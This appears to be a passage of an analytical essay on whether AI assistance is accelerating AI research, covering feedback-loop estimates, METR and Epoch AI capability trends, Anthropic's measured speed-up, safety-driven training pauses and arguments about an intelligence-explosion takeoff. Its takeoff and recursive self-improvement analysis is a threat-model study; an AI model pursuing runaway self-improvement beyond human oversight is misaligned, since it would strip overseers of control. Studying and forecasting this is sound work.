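Better tools can't improve a model that a company has already trained. Suppose an AI company gives its researchers a new coding agent in January. They may need three months to develop a better training method with it, three more to train a model with that method, and two more to test and release the model. The agent would first affect public benchmark scores in September. These durations are invented, but *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* acknowledges that there is a real delay between progress in methods and deployed models, if only because training takes time, and that its equations leave this delay out.

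AI companies can shorten part of this delay by using new models before they release them. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from a Georgetown University research centre, says that companies often do this for their own research. Outsiders who compare the trend with public release dates may therefore look for a new tool's effect too late, and may underestimate how capable companies' internal tools already are.

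A better way of running an existing model might reach customers within weeks, but a change to pre-training has to wait for the next large training run. Any acceleration in the trend would therefore be spread over several releases, and a one-time boost could start to fade before outsiders saw its full effect.

A delay of months could explain why the agents that companies adopted in early 2026 had little visible effect by that spring. But by autumn 2026, researchers had had more than a year and a half to use the agents of early 2025 and release the resulting models. If those earlier agents had no visible effect, such a delay can't be the reason. More likely, they gave little uplift, their boost was too small to detect, or something else slowed down.

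## Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

The calculations so far have treated AI help as an outside boost that either stays fixed or grows at an assumed rate. But better AI also helps researchers find better methods, which in turn produce better AI. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong this feedback loop must be for AI progress to keep accelerating without any more people or chips. They roughly estimated in September 2026 that the loop had about 60% of the required strength, but plausible changes to the inputs can raise the estimate above the required level.

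### A loop with three links

Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort improves algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1% and nothing else changes. The acceleration sustains itself if:

return to research × research effort's response to capabilities × capabilities' response to algorithmic efficiency > 1

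The first number, the return to research, is how much more efficient algorithms eventually become when research effort is 1% higher, allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The second is how much total research effort, which combines people, AI agents and experiments, rises when AI becomes 1% more capable. The third is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms are 1% more efficient and training compute stays the same.

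Each trip around the loop produces a gain equal to the previous one multiplied by the product. Suppose the product is 0.6, the return to research is 1, and a company hires people and buys chips that raise its research effort by 10%. Its algorithms eventually become about 10% more efficient. The better AI then adds about 6% to research effort, which raises efficiency by another 6%, then 3.6%, and so on. The feedback eventually dies out, with the gains adding up to about 25%, or 2.5 times the original gain. With a product of 0.9, the total would be 10 times the original gain. With a product above 1, each gain would be larger than the one before, and the total would have no limit.

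A loop below the threshold can still matter a lot. If companies kept adding people and chips at a steady rate, a product of 0.6 would eventually make algorithmic efficiency grow 2.5 times as fast as it would without feedback. If they stopped adding them, progress would slow, and each doubling of efficiency would take about a third longer than the one before. Without feedback, each doubling would take twice as long as the one before.

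### From a fourfold gain to 9% per point

Cunningham and colleagues use their estimate of about 1 for the return to research, and they use the ECI to measure capabilities. A 1% increase in training compute raises their measure by about 6.5%, and they assume that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency does the same. Doubling either one adds about 4.5 ECI points.

For the product to exceed 1, the remaining factor, research effort's response to better AI, must be more than 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15. This means one extra ECI point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

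Nobody has measured this directly. Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. They combine that gap with the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded. The product is 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold over the same gap.

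Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and Redwood Research complained that Anthropic had published almost nothing about how it ran the poll. The staff were also describing Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, so the 16-point distance may be wrong. With a distance of 12 points, the return would be about 12% per point.

Another reason to think 9% is too high is that the poll asked about people's productivity, but the condition depends on total research effort. That includes experiments, which need chips that AI can't supply. Under Greenblatt's rule, a fourfold labour speed-up makes research 2.14 times as fast. Spread over 16 points, that is about 5% per point, which lowers the product to about 0.3. Kwa's estimate from Anthropic's code gives about 0.2.

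### Why the feedback is probably getting stronger

The 9% is an average over more than a year, and later models probably contributed more per point than earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which was no use as a research assistant. The most recent step could therefore be above the threshold even though the average is below it.

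Anthropic's polls weakly suggest that the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself, but they are too rough to settle the question. A reader of Redwood Research's post calculated that the reported gain was 59% higher for Mythos Preview than for Opus 4.6. That increase would exceed the threshold if the two models were less than about three ECI points apart. But the earlier poll covered only 16 people.

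Spending on AI agents provides another way to estimate how much research effort responds to better AI. If companies divide their research budgets sensibly, this response equals the agents' share of the budget multiplied by the value of having better agents rather than more of them. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that put this value between 0.15 and 0.3 per ECI point. A 9% response would then require agents to account for 30% to 60% of research spending, and reaching the threshold would require at least half.

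Cunningham and colleagues think the real share is still low. If it were 10%, the response would be only 1.5% to 3% per point, and the product would be between 0.1 and 0.2. The estimates behind this method date from 2023 and combine separate studies of older models, so they may understate the value of newer ones. Still, the result is another sign that 9% is too high.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This is the best evidence that the feedback is getting stronger. But a share can't exceed 100%, so OpenAI's must have started at 1% or less and can't keep growing that fast for long.

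### How easily the verdict changes

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, and both rates are uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that efficiency grows tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times, and Anson Ho, who made the estimate, says his answer might change from one day to the next. The table shows how much one ECI point would have to raise research productivity in each case, with the response of capabilities held at 6.5.

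| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Threshold if research effort triples each year | Threshold if it grows fivefold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 24% | 36% |
| 3 times | 15% | 23% |
| 10 times | 7% | 11% |
| 50 times | 4% | 6% |

If efficiency grows tenfold a year and research effort triples, the estimated 9% is enough for the feedback to sustain itself, with a product of about 1.2. If effort grows nearly fourfold instead, the product falls below 1. The surge in agent use at OpenAI suggests that research effort responds more strongly to better AI, which raises the product. But it also suggests that effort has been growing faster than the calculation assumes, which lowers the return to research and therefore the product. Cunningham and colleagues kept the lower growth rate for effort partly because their threefold figure for efficiency comes from a 2024 study, done before agents mattered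 much. Anyone who uses a newer figure for efficiency should also use a newer one for effort.

The ECI provides a check on the tenfold figure. If efficiency tripled and training compute grew 4.5-fold each year, a response of 6.5 would add about 17 points a year. That matches the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which was 20 points over about 14 months. Tenfold efficiency growth with the same compute growth would add about 25 points a year, more than the observed gain. With no growth in training compute, tenfold efficiency growth would add 15. Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, so the tenfold figure could be right for that period.

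Epoch AI thinks most of this fast progress may come from carefully selected or AI-generated training data, and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. If so, that spending should count as research effort. If it has grown faster than staff and experiments, the return to research is lower than the tenfold figure suggests.

The 6.5 figure is also uncertain because it measures how capabilities respond to more compute, and better methods may not have the same effect. Epoch AI notes that most of the gain measured in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* came from two methods that help mainly in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a new method is useless until the company has enough compute to use it. Automated researchers could then discover excellent methods that did little until the company got more chips. But developers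 may have found methods that suit large runs because they were expecting large runs. If the supply of chips stopped growing, AI systems could look for methods that suit small runs, as academic researchers already do.

Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. That seems right. Correcting for compute and for staff optimism makes a product well below 1 more likely for the period up to spring 2026, but it doesn't justify much confidence about the following year.

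### Loops outside the calculation

The calculation also leaves out some feedback. Better AI earns a company more money, which it can spend on chips and data for the next model. Cunningham and colleagues think this effect is obviously present in AI companies, but expect it to be slower than the loop through research. Agents can also find ways to run agents with less compute, so the same chips support more of them. METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun suggests this loop is weak for now, since spending more on agents soon stopped producing further gains.

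Companies also learn from one another through published research, shared software and staff who change jobs. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows that this can push a whole industry over the threshold when no single company has reached it. Suppose two companies each have a product of 0.6 from their own improvements and gain another 0.5 from the other's. Together they reach 1.1. These numbers are invented, and no one has measured how much companies gain from one another this way, but a calculation based on a single company could miss this effect.

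### Growth spurts

A loop can also be strong for a while and then weaken, which produces the growth spurts mentioned earlier. If training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI helps improve only one of them, the first 1% gain in that process's efficiency makes training about 0.5% more efficient. Once the process is ten times as efficient, it uses only a small part of the compute, and another 1% gain makes training only about 0.09% more efficient. The same improvement then contributes less than a fifth as much to the loop, even though AI is as good at the task as before.

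Spurts are most likely in work where people or software can easily check the results, such as making a finished model run faster or give better answers. New model designs are harder to check, because a design that looks good in a small test may fail in a large training run. A company's measured feedback might therefore rise above 1 while agents work through the easy improvements, then drop again unless they also learn to make the harder ones. Burtsev gets a similar result from a model in which each approach to AI has a limit. Progress gets harder near the limit until the loop falls back below the threshold, and a major scientific advance can raise the limit.

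### Getting better at AI research and little else

The loop requires AI to get better only at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. In a narrow acceleration, training would become more efficient at an increasing rate, while AI's usefulness to a hospital or a law firm might improve no faster than before.

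They consider this more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. Computers can score attempts at programming, mathematics and games automatically, so AI systems can practise them on a huge scale. Many other jobs lack both a clear score and enough data to learn from. However, a system working only to raise its benchmark scores might discover a way for AI to learn from very few examples and keep learning while in use, which would help with almost everything.

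*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a similar problem with measuring progress. METR's time horizon could in principle rise to infinity if a system became perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer tasks in the test, but that system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job. Likewise, unlimited computing efficiency might not help with tasks whose answers nobody can score.

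### How long one trip takes

The condition determines whether gains grow with each trip around the loop, but how fast they grow in calendar time also depends on how long each trip takes. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, calls this the generation time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. It can be seconds for an agent that rewrites the software around itself, months for a better method of pre-training, and decades for a new way of making chips. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes.

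Suppose each trip around the feedback loop doubles algorithmic efficiency. The first trip takes 12 months, and each later one takes half as long as the one before because better AI works faster. The trips take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, so in theory infinitely many fit into two years. Now suppose that training and testing a model always takes at least three months, so no trip can be shorter than that. Efficiency then doubles only four times in the first two years and eight times in the first three. From the third trip on, it doubles every three months, which is four times as fast as at the start but no longer accelerating.

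Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is likely, because some steps always take time. He thinks AI progress could have rising growth rates while trips get shorter, then continue at a fast but steady rate, and finally level off as AI approaches some limit. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026), he said that the feedback probably wouldn't cause an intelligence explosion. But a steady rate could still be dangerous. If AI made progress ten times as fast and the speed-up then stopped growing, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

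Ord also warns against relying too much on a product measured over a short period. A value above 1 is some evidence that an explosion is under way, but the feedback could weaken later, and a value below 1 could rise. Cunningham and colleagues agree that their condition describes only the moment of measurement. If the value is close to 1, small measurement errors could also change which side of 1 it appears to be on.

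If each trip around the feedback loop is slow, it would be hard to notice when the loop becomes self-sustaining. With a product of 1.2, an extra gain grows by 20% on each trip and needs nearly four trips to double. That is about two and a half years if a trip takes eight months, and less than eight months if a trip takes two. Burtsev concludes that a loop can become self-sustaining well before anyone sees an acceleration. A company that buys many more chips can also make rapid progress while its loop is still too weak to sustain itself.

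### What AI companies could publish

Outsiders can't measure most of these quantities, but the companies can. Cunningham and colleagues list data that they think companies could share publicly:

| Data | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models released since 2024, including later stages of training | Growth in algorithmic efficiency, and so the return to research |
| Research staff by role and seniority, and spending on experiments over time | Growth in research effort, and how much a shortage of experiments holds it back |
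| Total research spending, with an index of what researchers and chips cost | Growth in research effort, as a check on the separate figures |
| Spending on running AI agents for research | Research effort's response to better AI |
| Algorithmic efficiency in small and large training runs | Whether capabilities respond to better methods as they do to more compute |
| How much more money a company can raise or earn with a better model | The strength of the loop through revenue and investment |

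The first item would show whether efficiency has been growing threefold or tenfold, a difference large enough to change the conclusion. Figures for spending on agents may be even more useful, because outsiders have almost none and they bear on the most uncertain of the three links.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a randomized trial to measure how much a more capable model helps. A company could give some staff its newest model and others the previous one. This would avoid requiring anyone to work without AI, which spoiled METR's second trial. But the effect of a one-point ECI gap would be hard to measure. The margin of error in METR's first trial was much too wide to distinguish a 9% gain from a 15% one. Comparing models several points apart would make the effect easier to detect.

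To find out how well labour can replace compute, a company could randomly give its teams different amounts of each. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that varies AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Ord would also estimate generation times, especially for pre-training and for the later training in which models practise tasks with answers a computer can check. Companies could do this from their own project schedules.

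## Have capability trends sped up, and is AI assistance the cause?

Progress on several public measures sped up in 2024, too early for coding agents to have caused it. Anthropic's data show another acceleration from October 2025. AI assistance is a much more plausible cause of this later acceleration, but researchers disagree about how much of it AI assistance explains.

### What the public measures show

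METR's time horizon has the longest record of the measures in use. Estimates of its doubling time have fallen substantially since the first.

| Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, first estimate | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Since 2023, estimate of January 2026 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024, estimate of January 2026 | 89 days | 17-fold |
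| Later readings in 2026 | about 4 months | 8-fold |

Part of the fall in doubling time comes from better measurement. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, the doubling time for models since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR attributes this to new estimates for models it had already tested. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. In March, METR made a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the 89-day estimate was probably too short. The later estimates of about four months therefore don't mean that progress slowed during 2026.

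The trend probably did steepen in 2024, though. According to the blog post *METR Time Horizons*, METR's first report already mentioned that horizons might be doubling every three to five months, but only six data points supported this.

The newest models are too capable for METR's time-horizon test to measure accurately. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at "at least" 16 hours, the upper end of what its tasks could measure. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays MIT Technology Review's account that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. If "exponentially" is meant strictly, their doubling times were holding steady. Models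 did worse on tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

The ECI shows a similar change in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The rate has changed little since. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best score rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year.

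AISI found in May 2026 that the latest models performed above the earlier trend on cybersecurity tasks. This suggests faster progress in one field, which developers could have caused by training models more heavily for cybersecurity.

### How Epoch AI tested for an acceleration

A line through a handful of models can seem to bend by chance, so in April 2026 Epoch AI tested eight possible curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on a set of coding problems called WeirdML V2. It fitted each curve to the early data, used it to predict later scores, then added the next model and repeated. It judged the curves by their errors over the following six months, which penalises a curve that fits old data closely but forecasts badly.

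A single straight line fitted poorly on three of the four measures. A pair of lines fitted those best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single line fitted best.

Epoch AI's result weakly supports a shift to a steeper line in 2024 over a curve that keeps bending upward. On each of the three measures that accelerated, several curves with rising growth rates predicted almost as well as the steeper line.

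### Why coding agents can't explain the 2024 change

Claude Code arrived in February 2025, ten months after the break that Epoch AI found in the ECI, and code per person at Anthropic was still flat in 2024. Something other than AI assistance must have caused this first acceleration, unless researchers were already getting a lot of help that didn't show up in the amount of code.

The date of the break is approximate, but it falls before OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, later in 2024. This slightly weakens the explanation based on reasoning models. But Epoch AI uses "reasoning" to cover several changes that happened within a few months of each other, including more computing power while a model answers and heavier use of reinforcement learning.

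The time horizons that Anthropic cites also do not show faster growth after coding agents arrived. Claude Opus 3 managed four-minute tasks in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks a year after that. The time horizon thus doubled 4.5 times in the year before coding agents spread and three times in the year after. METR's January table lists Sonnet 3.7 at only 60 minutes, which would make the two years nearly equal, at 3.9 and 3.6 doublings.

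From 2025 to mid-2026, code per engineer at Anthropic rose several-fold, while the best ECI score kept rising at about the same rate. This is good evidence that progress doesn't rise in proportion to code, but it doesn't rule out a modest speed-up. At 15 points a year, the best score would have risen by about 16 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, and it actually rose by 17. Kwa's figures for code at Anthropic imply a research speed-up of about 1.3 in late 2025. If that had applied to the whole field throughout the period, the gain would have been about 18 points. With the speed-up of 1.77 that he derived for the second quarter of 2026, it would have been about 21 or 22.

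This result is closer to no effect than to a large one. But the AI assistance available in mid-2026 came too late to shape most of the models in this comparison, and two models are too few to detect a difference between 16 points and 18. The timing is therefore evidence against AI assistance as the cause of the 2024 break and against a large effect on public models before autumn 2026.

### Reinforcement learning and easily checked skills

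In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. This works best when a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration consist largely of such tasks.

Progress didn't speed up on WeirdML V2, which also tests code but gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on working under such limits, which would explain the result. If AI assistance had sped up every part of AI research, these scores should probably have accelerated too. However, the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a real change.

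When developers train models on the skills that benchmarks test, benchmark trends become a poor guide to general progress. Naam argues that benchmark designers prefer clear-cut tasks because a computer has to be able to mark them, and that the gap between benchmark forecasts and real work is growing. This objection is about what benchmarks cover, so AI assistance could still be making models improve faster on the tasks that a computer can mark.

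More compute for reinforcement learning is another possible cause. *METR Time Horizons* links it to the faster growth in time horizons and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. If reinforcement learning started at 1% of a company's training compute and grew 20-fold a year while the total grew 4.5-fold, it would take up 88% of the total after three years. From then on, it could grow hardly any faster than the total.

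By September 2026, the ECI showed no such slowdown. The boost from reinforcement learning may not have run out yet, or AI assistance may have started to replace it. Either would produce the same straight line, and outsiders would need the companies' compute records to tell them apart.

### Todd's four signals

In May 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Todd looked at four kinds of evidence: benchmarks, revenue, researchers' productivity and the price of compute.

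Outside estimates gave Mythos Preview a score of about 161 on Epoch AI's benchmark index (ECI), roughly on trend for the whole field. On Anthropic's own version of the index, it represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd thought the two indices probably tested different skills, but one of his readers pointed out that both figures came from the same Anthropic scores, which someone had converted to Epoch AI's scale to compare them with other companies' models. So the model was a big step for Anthropic but an ordinary one for the field, as we would expect if Anthropic had been behind and was catching up.

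Claude Opus 4.6, the model before Mythos Preview, was slightly above METR's time-horizon trend at a 50% success rate and on or just below it at 80%. Todd used Anthropic's index to estimate that Mythos Preview would reach a time horizon of about 40 hours at 50% and six hours at 80%. METR's estimate of "at least" 16 hours at 50% is consistent with the 40-hour figure but isn't enough to confirm it.

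Todd considered four explanations for the jump. The first was chance or catching up. The second was an unusually large training run, since Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use and might be about five times as large. The third was that AI had learned general skills for planning and correcting errors, which would carry over from tasks that take weeks to tasks that take months. A reader doubted this, because a junior programmer who can build a large feature in several weeks can't automatically direct a project that takes years. The fourth was that AI had made Anthropic's researchers much faster. He favoured the first two, partly because he thought the productivity gain was too small to explain the jump.

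Revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But total revenue growth could accelerate like this even if no single company's growth did. Suppose one of two companies starts with 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while the other grows 10-fold a year. Their total revenue grows about 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year. Todd thought something similar was happening as Anthropic caught up with OpenAI.

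Todd's most unusual signal was the price of compute, which normally falls by about 30% a year but had risen 30% in four months. He estimated that a chip renting for $2 an hour could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If AI workers became as good as people who earn $50 an hour, companies would bid far more for the chips. The price rise could mean that this had begun, or that coding agents had suddenly become popular, but neither would show that AI research was moving faster.

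Todd named several things to watch over the following months, including whether the next one or two major models would also be above trend on the ECI. Up to September, the index kept rising at close to its old rate, so the public data didn't confirm an acceleration.

### The steeper line at Anthropic

Anthropic has come to attribute more of its faster progress to AI. In April, it reported faster progress in the system card for Mythos Preview but credited human research. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up from AI of at least 1.5 times, and that the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 estimated about 1.7 times.

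The public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report said that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below 2, and although the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that mid-July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

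METR's own 1.9-fold estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the estimate is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because METR included unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that there were three such models and that Anthropic finished training them between July and October.

From the public models alone, thezvi points out, someone could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and then continued at its old rate. If Anthropic had been gaining 10 points a year and then gained 7 more in a single jump, its models would improve by 17 points that year, 1.7 times the usual amount, but by only 10 the following year. The three unreleased models continued to improve at the faster rate, which makes a single jump less likely.

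The comparison may still exaggerate the acceleration, because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the whole field gained 15 points a year but Anthropic gained only 12, a 1.9-fold acceleration would take Anthropic to about 23 points a year, only 1.5 times the field's rate. METR lists this as a reason its estimate may be too high, along with the index's focus on tasks that are easy to check. METR also says the estimate may be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen again and the index has sometimes understated how much new models could do in practice.

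Anthropic's slow start and unreleased models could explain much of why its capability trend sped up when the public ECI trend didn't. Anthropic could have gone from improving more slowly than the field to improving faster, and the public data didn't include its best models. Other companies may also have gained less from AI assistance than Anthropic did, but no outside group has published a comparable study of them.

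### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR reached its figure of about 80% partly by ruling out causes besides training compute. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but according to Rodriguez, METR thought these couldn't explain why it had lasted. METR says causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, so the 80% applies to October 2026, not the whole year.

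The conclusion is credible, because METR had records of staff numbers, compute and algorithmic efficiency, and interviewed about 15 key people. According to thezvi, the METR team had not expected a large acceleration. But the conclusion is still a judgement, and members of the team disagreed about the evidence.

Compute for experiments is a stronger alternative explanation for the acceleration than compute for training. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has good reason to give them more compute, because each can make use of more experiments. Once he accounts for this, the share of the acceleration he attributes to AI falls below half.

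By Greenblatt's numbers, the estimate of how much AI has helped depends heavily on how fast compute for research has grown. The 1.7-fold speed-up attributed to AI alone in METR's figures requires research to go about 2.1 times as fast. If compute for research stayed on its old trend, researchers would have to be about 3.8 times as productive. If it rose to 2.1 times its old trend, they would need to be only 2.1 times as productive, which is close to the more cautious estimates from surveys and code. In that case, AI help alone would make overall progress about 1.3 times as fast and account for a little over a third of the extra speed.

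These figures are illustrative, and they hold only if research compute grew faster than before. The share credited to AI also depends on what one counts. If Anthropic bought more compute for experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive, then without AI it would have had neither the productivity gain nor the extra compute. METR's larger share would then be closer to the right answer for someone asking what would happen without AI. Tadepalli's smaller share is more useful to a government considering limits on research compute, and he thinks his result favours such limits.

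Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, twice the gain staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. By Greenblatt's numbers, a true 12-fold gain would make overall progress almost 3 times as fast, at the very top of METR's range. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because respondents put little effort into their answers.

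### What company leaders claim

In a September 12 essay, Amodei argued that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He called on AI companies to slow down. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR was examining Anthropic's data at the time. METR's findings support his argument as it applies to Anthropic, but they don't cover the rest of the industry.

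In the same month, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote an essay about the dangers of faster AI progress. He treated automated research as coming, and said the core challenge was keeping people involved rather than "getting there". Kahn reports the figures that OpenAI published alongside the essay, but they mostly measure activity and don't show that OpenAI's models are improving faster than before. The public ECI, which includes those models, has stayed near its old pace.

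The two men have reasons to exaggerate progress, since their companies depend on investors and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. But they used their claims to argue for slowing down, which is not an obvious way to attract investors. Their claims mainly lack a measure of progress at OpenAI like the one METR produced for Anthropic.

### How the training pauses blur the latest data

Pachocki also expected AI progress to depend increasingly on how well companies can monitor their models. Safety problems were already interrupting training. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy, and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28. After another incident on September 20, it paused training of its most capable models and later shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic paused its riskier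 reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks in the summer.

A pause that delays a release can hide faster progress. Suppose the best ECI score would normally rise by eight points between two releases six months apart, which is 16 points a year. If AI help makes progress 12% faster, the gain rises to nine points, but if a pause also delays the second release by a month, those nine points are spread over seven months. That is about 15 points a year, so progress seems to have slowed slightly.

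Delaying a large training run can make steady progress look like a sudden leap. Researchers can keep testing ideas in small experiments while the run waits, and the next model then includes all the improvements from the delay. Shelving a model creates a similar problem, because its gains appear in public only when a later model includes them.

The pauses may also have reduced AI assistance. OpenAI's researchers may have got less help from their agents for a while after the July shutdown. Anthropic's pause overlapped with METR's investigation and perhaps with the training of the unreleased models. If the pause held those models back, progress would have been faster without it than METR measured.

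To correct for this, outsiders would need to know when each model finished training, how long any pause lasted and what work continued during it. Without that information, they can't tell from one or two releases in autumn 2026 whether the trend has changed.

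## What does missing acceleration say about a takeoff soon?

A takeoff is a period in which AI improves itself so quickly that it leaves human abilities far behind within a few years. The idea dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. He said this would lead to an "intelligence explosion", as Salvaggio (2026) recounts in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

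People who doubt that a takeoff is near often point to trend lines. If AI help were about to set off runaway progress, it should already be speeding progress up. Until November 2026, public measures showed little sign of that beyond the change in 2024, which came too early for coding agents to have caused it. So a takeoff soon is less likely than company statements suggest. This reasoning is sound, but its strength depends on how much a coming takeoff would have sped up progress by now.

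### Naam's version of the argument

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, made this argument and three others in a September 2026 essay on the blog Noahpinion. The blog's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises all four: AI can do only short pieces of research alone, each gain in capability speeds up research by less than the last, further progress takes exponentially more compute and money, and AI progress showed no sign yet of accelerating.

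Some acceleration would not prove Naam wrong, because he doesn't claim that AI help is useless. He distinguishes five types of self-improvement, from tools that make researchers more productive to a runaway loop, and he expects AI to improve itself without people at some point. But he thinks that even fully automated research would face diminishing returns, and that a runaway loop would require a major conceptual breakthrough.

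Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, based on a model in which improving AI gets harder at every step. Cunningham and colleagues measure the loop's strength as a product of three elasticities, and the loop sustains itself when that product exceeds 1. If Naam measures strength the same way, his estimate puts the product between 0.1 and 0.2. Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate is 0.6, which would need to rise only about 1.7-fold. Naam's range matches the lowest of their estimates, which they based on how little companies seemed to spend on agents.

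We can roughly check this against METR's November findings. If AI alone made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, research there must have gone about 2.1 times as fast. With steady growth in people and chips, a loop as weak as Naam's would eventually make methods improve only 1.1 to 1.6 times as fast, depending on whether we also count the AI help that comes from larger training runs. Sustaining a rate 2.1 times as fast would require a product of about 0.3 to 0.5, so the loop would be stronger than Naam thinks but still too weak to run away. But the speedup could be temporary, caused by a sudden improvement in agents even with a weaker loop, or by the first months of a much stronger loop.

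Naam also compares forecasts with OpenAI's records of its researchers' tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human intervention 86% of the time. He estimates that their success rate was 80% on tasks of roughly 15 minutes. The *AI 2027* scenario had forecast that models would reach that rate on tasks of about 11 hours in July 2026, which is 44 times as long.

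Much of that gap comes from comparing different kinds of task. On METR's coding tasks, Claude Mythos Preview reached about three hours at 80% success. Naam's own conversion from the ECI gives about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. By that measure, the forecast was only about two months early. The comparison, which Naam acknowledges isn't like for like, is good evidence that real research is harder to automate than benchmarks suggest, but weak evidence that progress has fallen behind the forecast.

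### How much seeing nothing should change a forecast

Suppose Ana, the hypothetical researcher, thinks the loop is equally likely to be strong enough to lead to a takeoff soon or too weak to do so. She gives a 70% chance that a strong loop would have produced a visible acceleration by now. She gives a 20% chance that an acceleration would be visible even with a weak loop, since a jump in spending or a lucky run of models can also steepen a trend.

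She then looks at the data and sees no acceleration. That outcome had a probability of 0.3 with a strong loop and 0.8 with a weak one. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a strong loop:

0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.27

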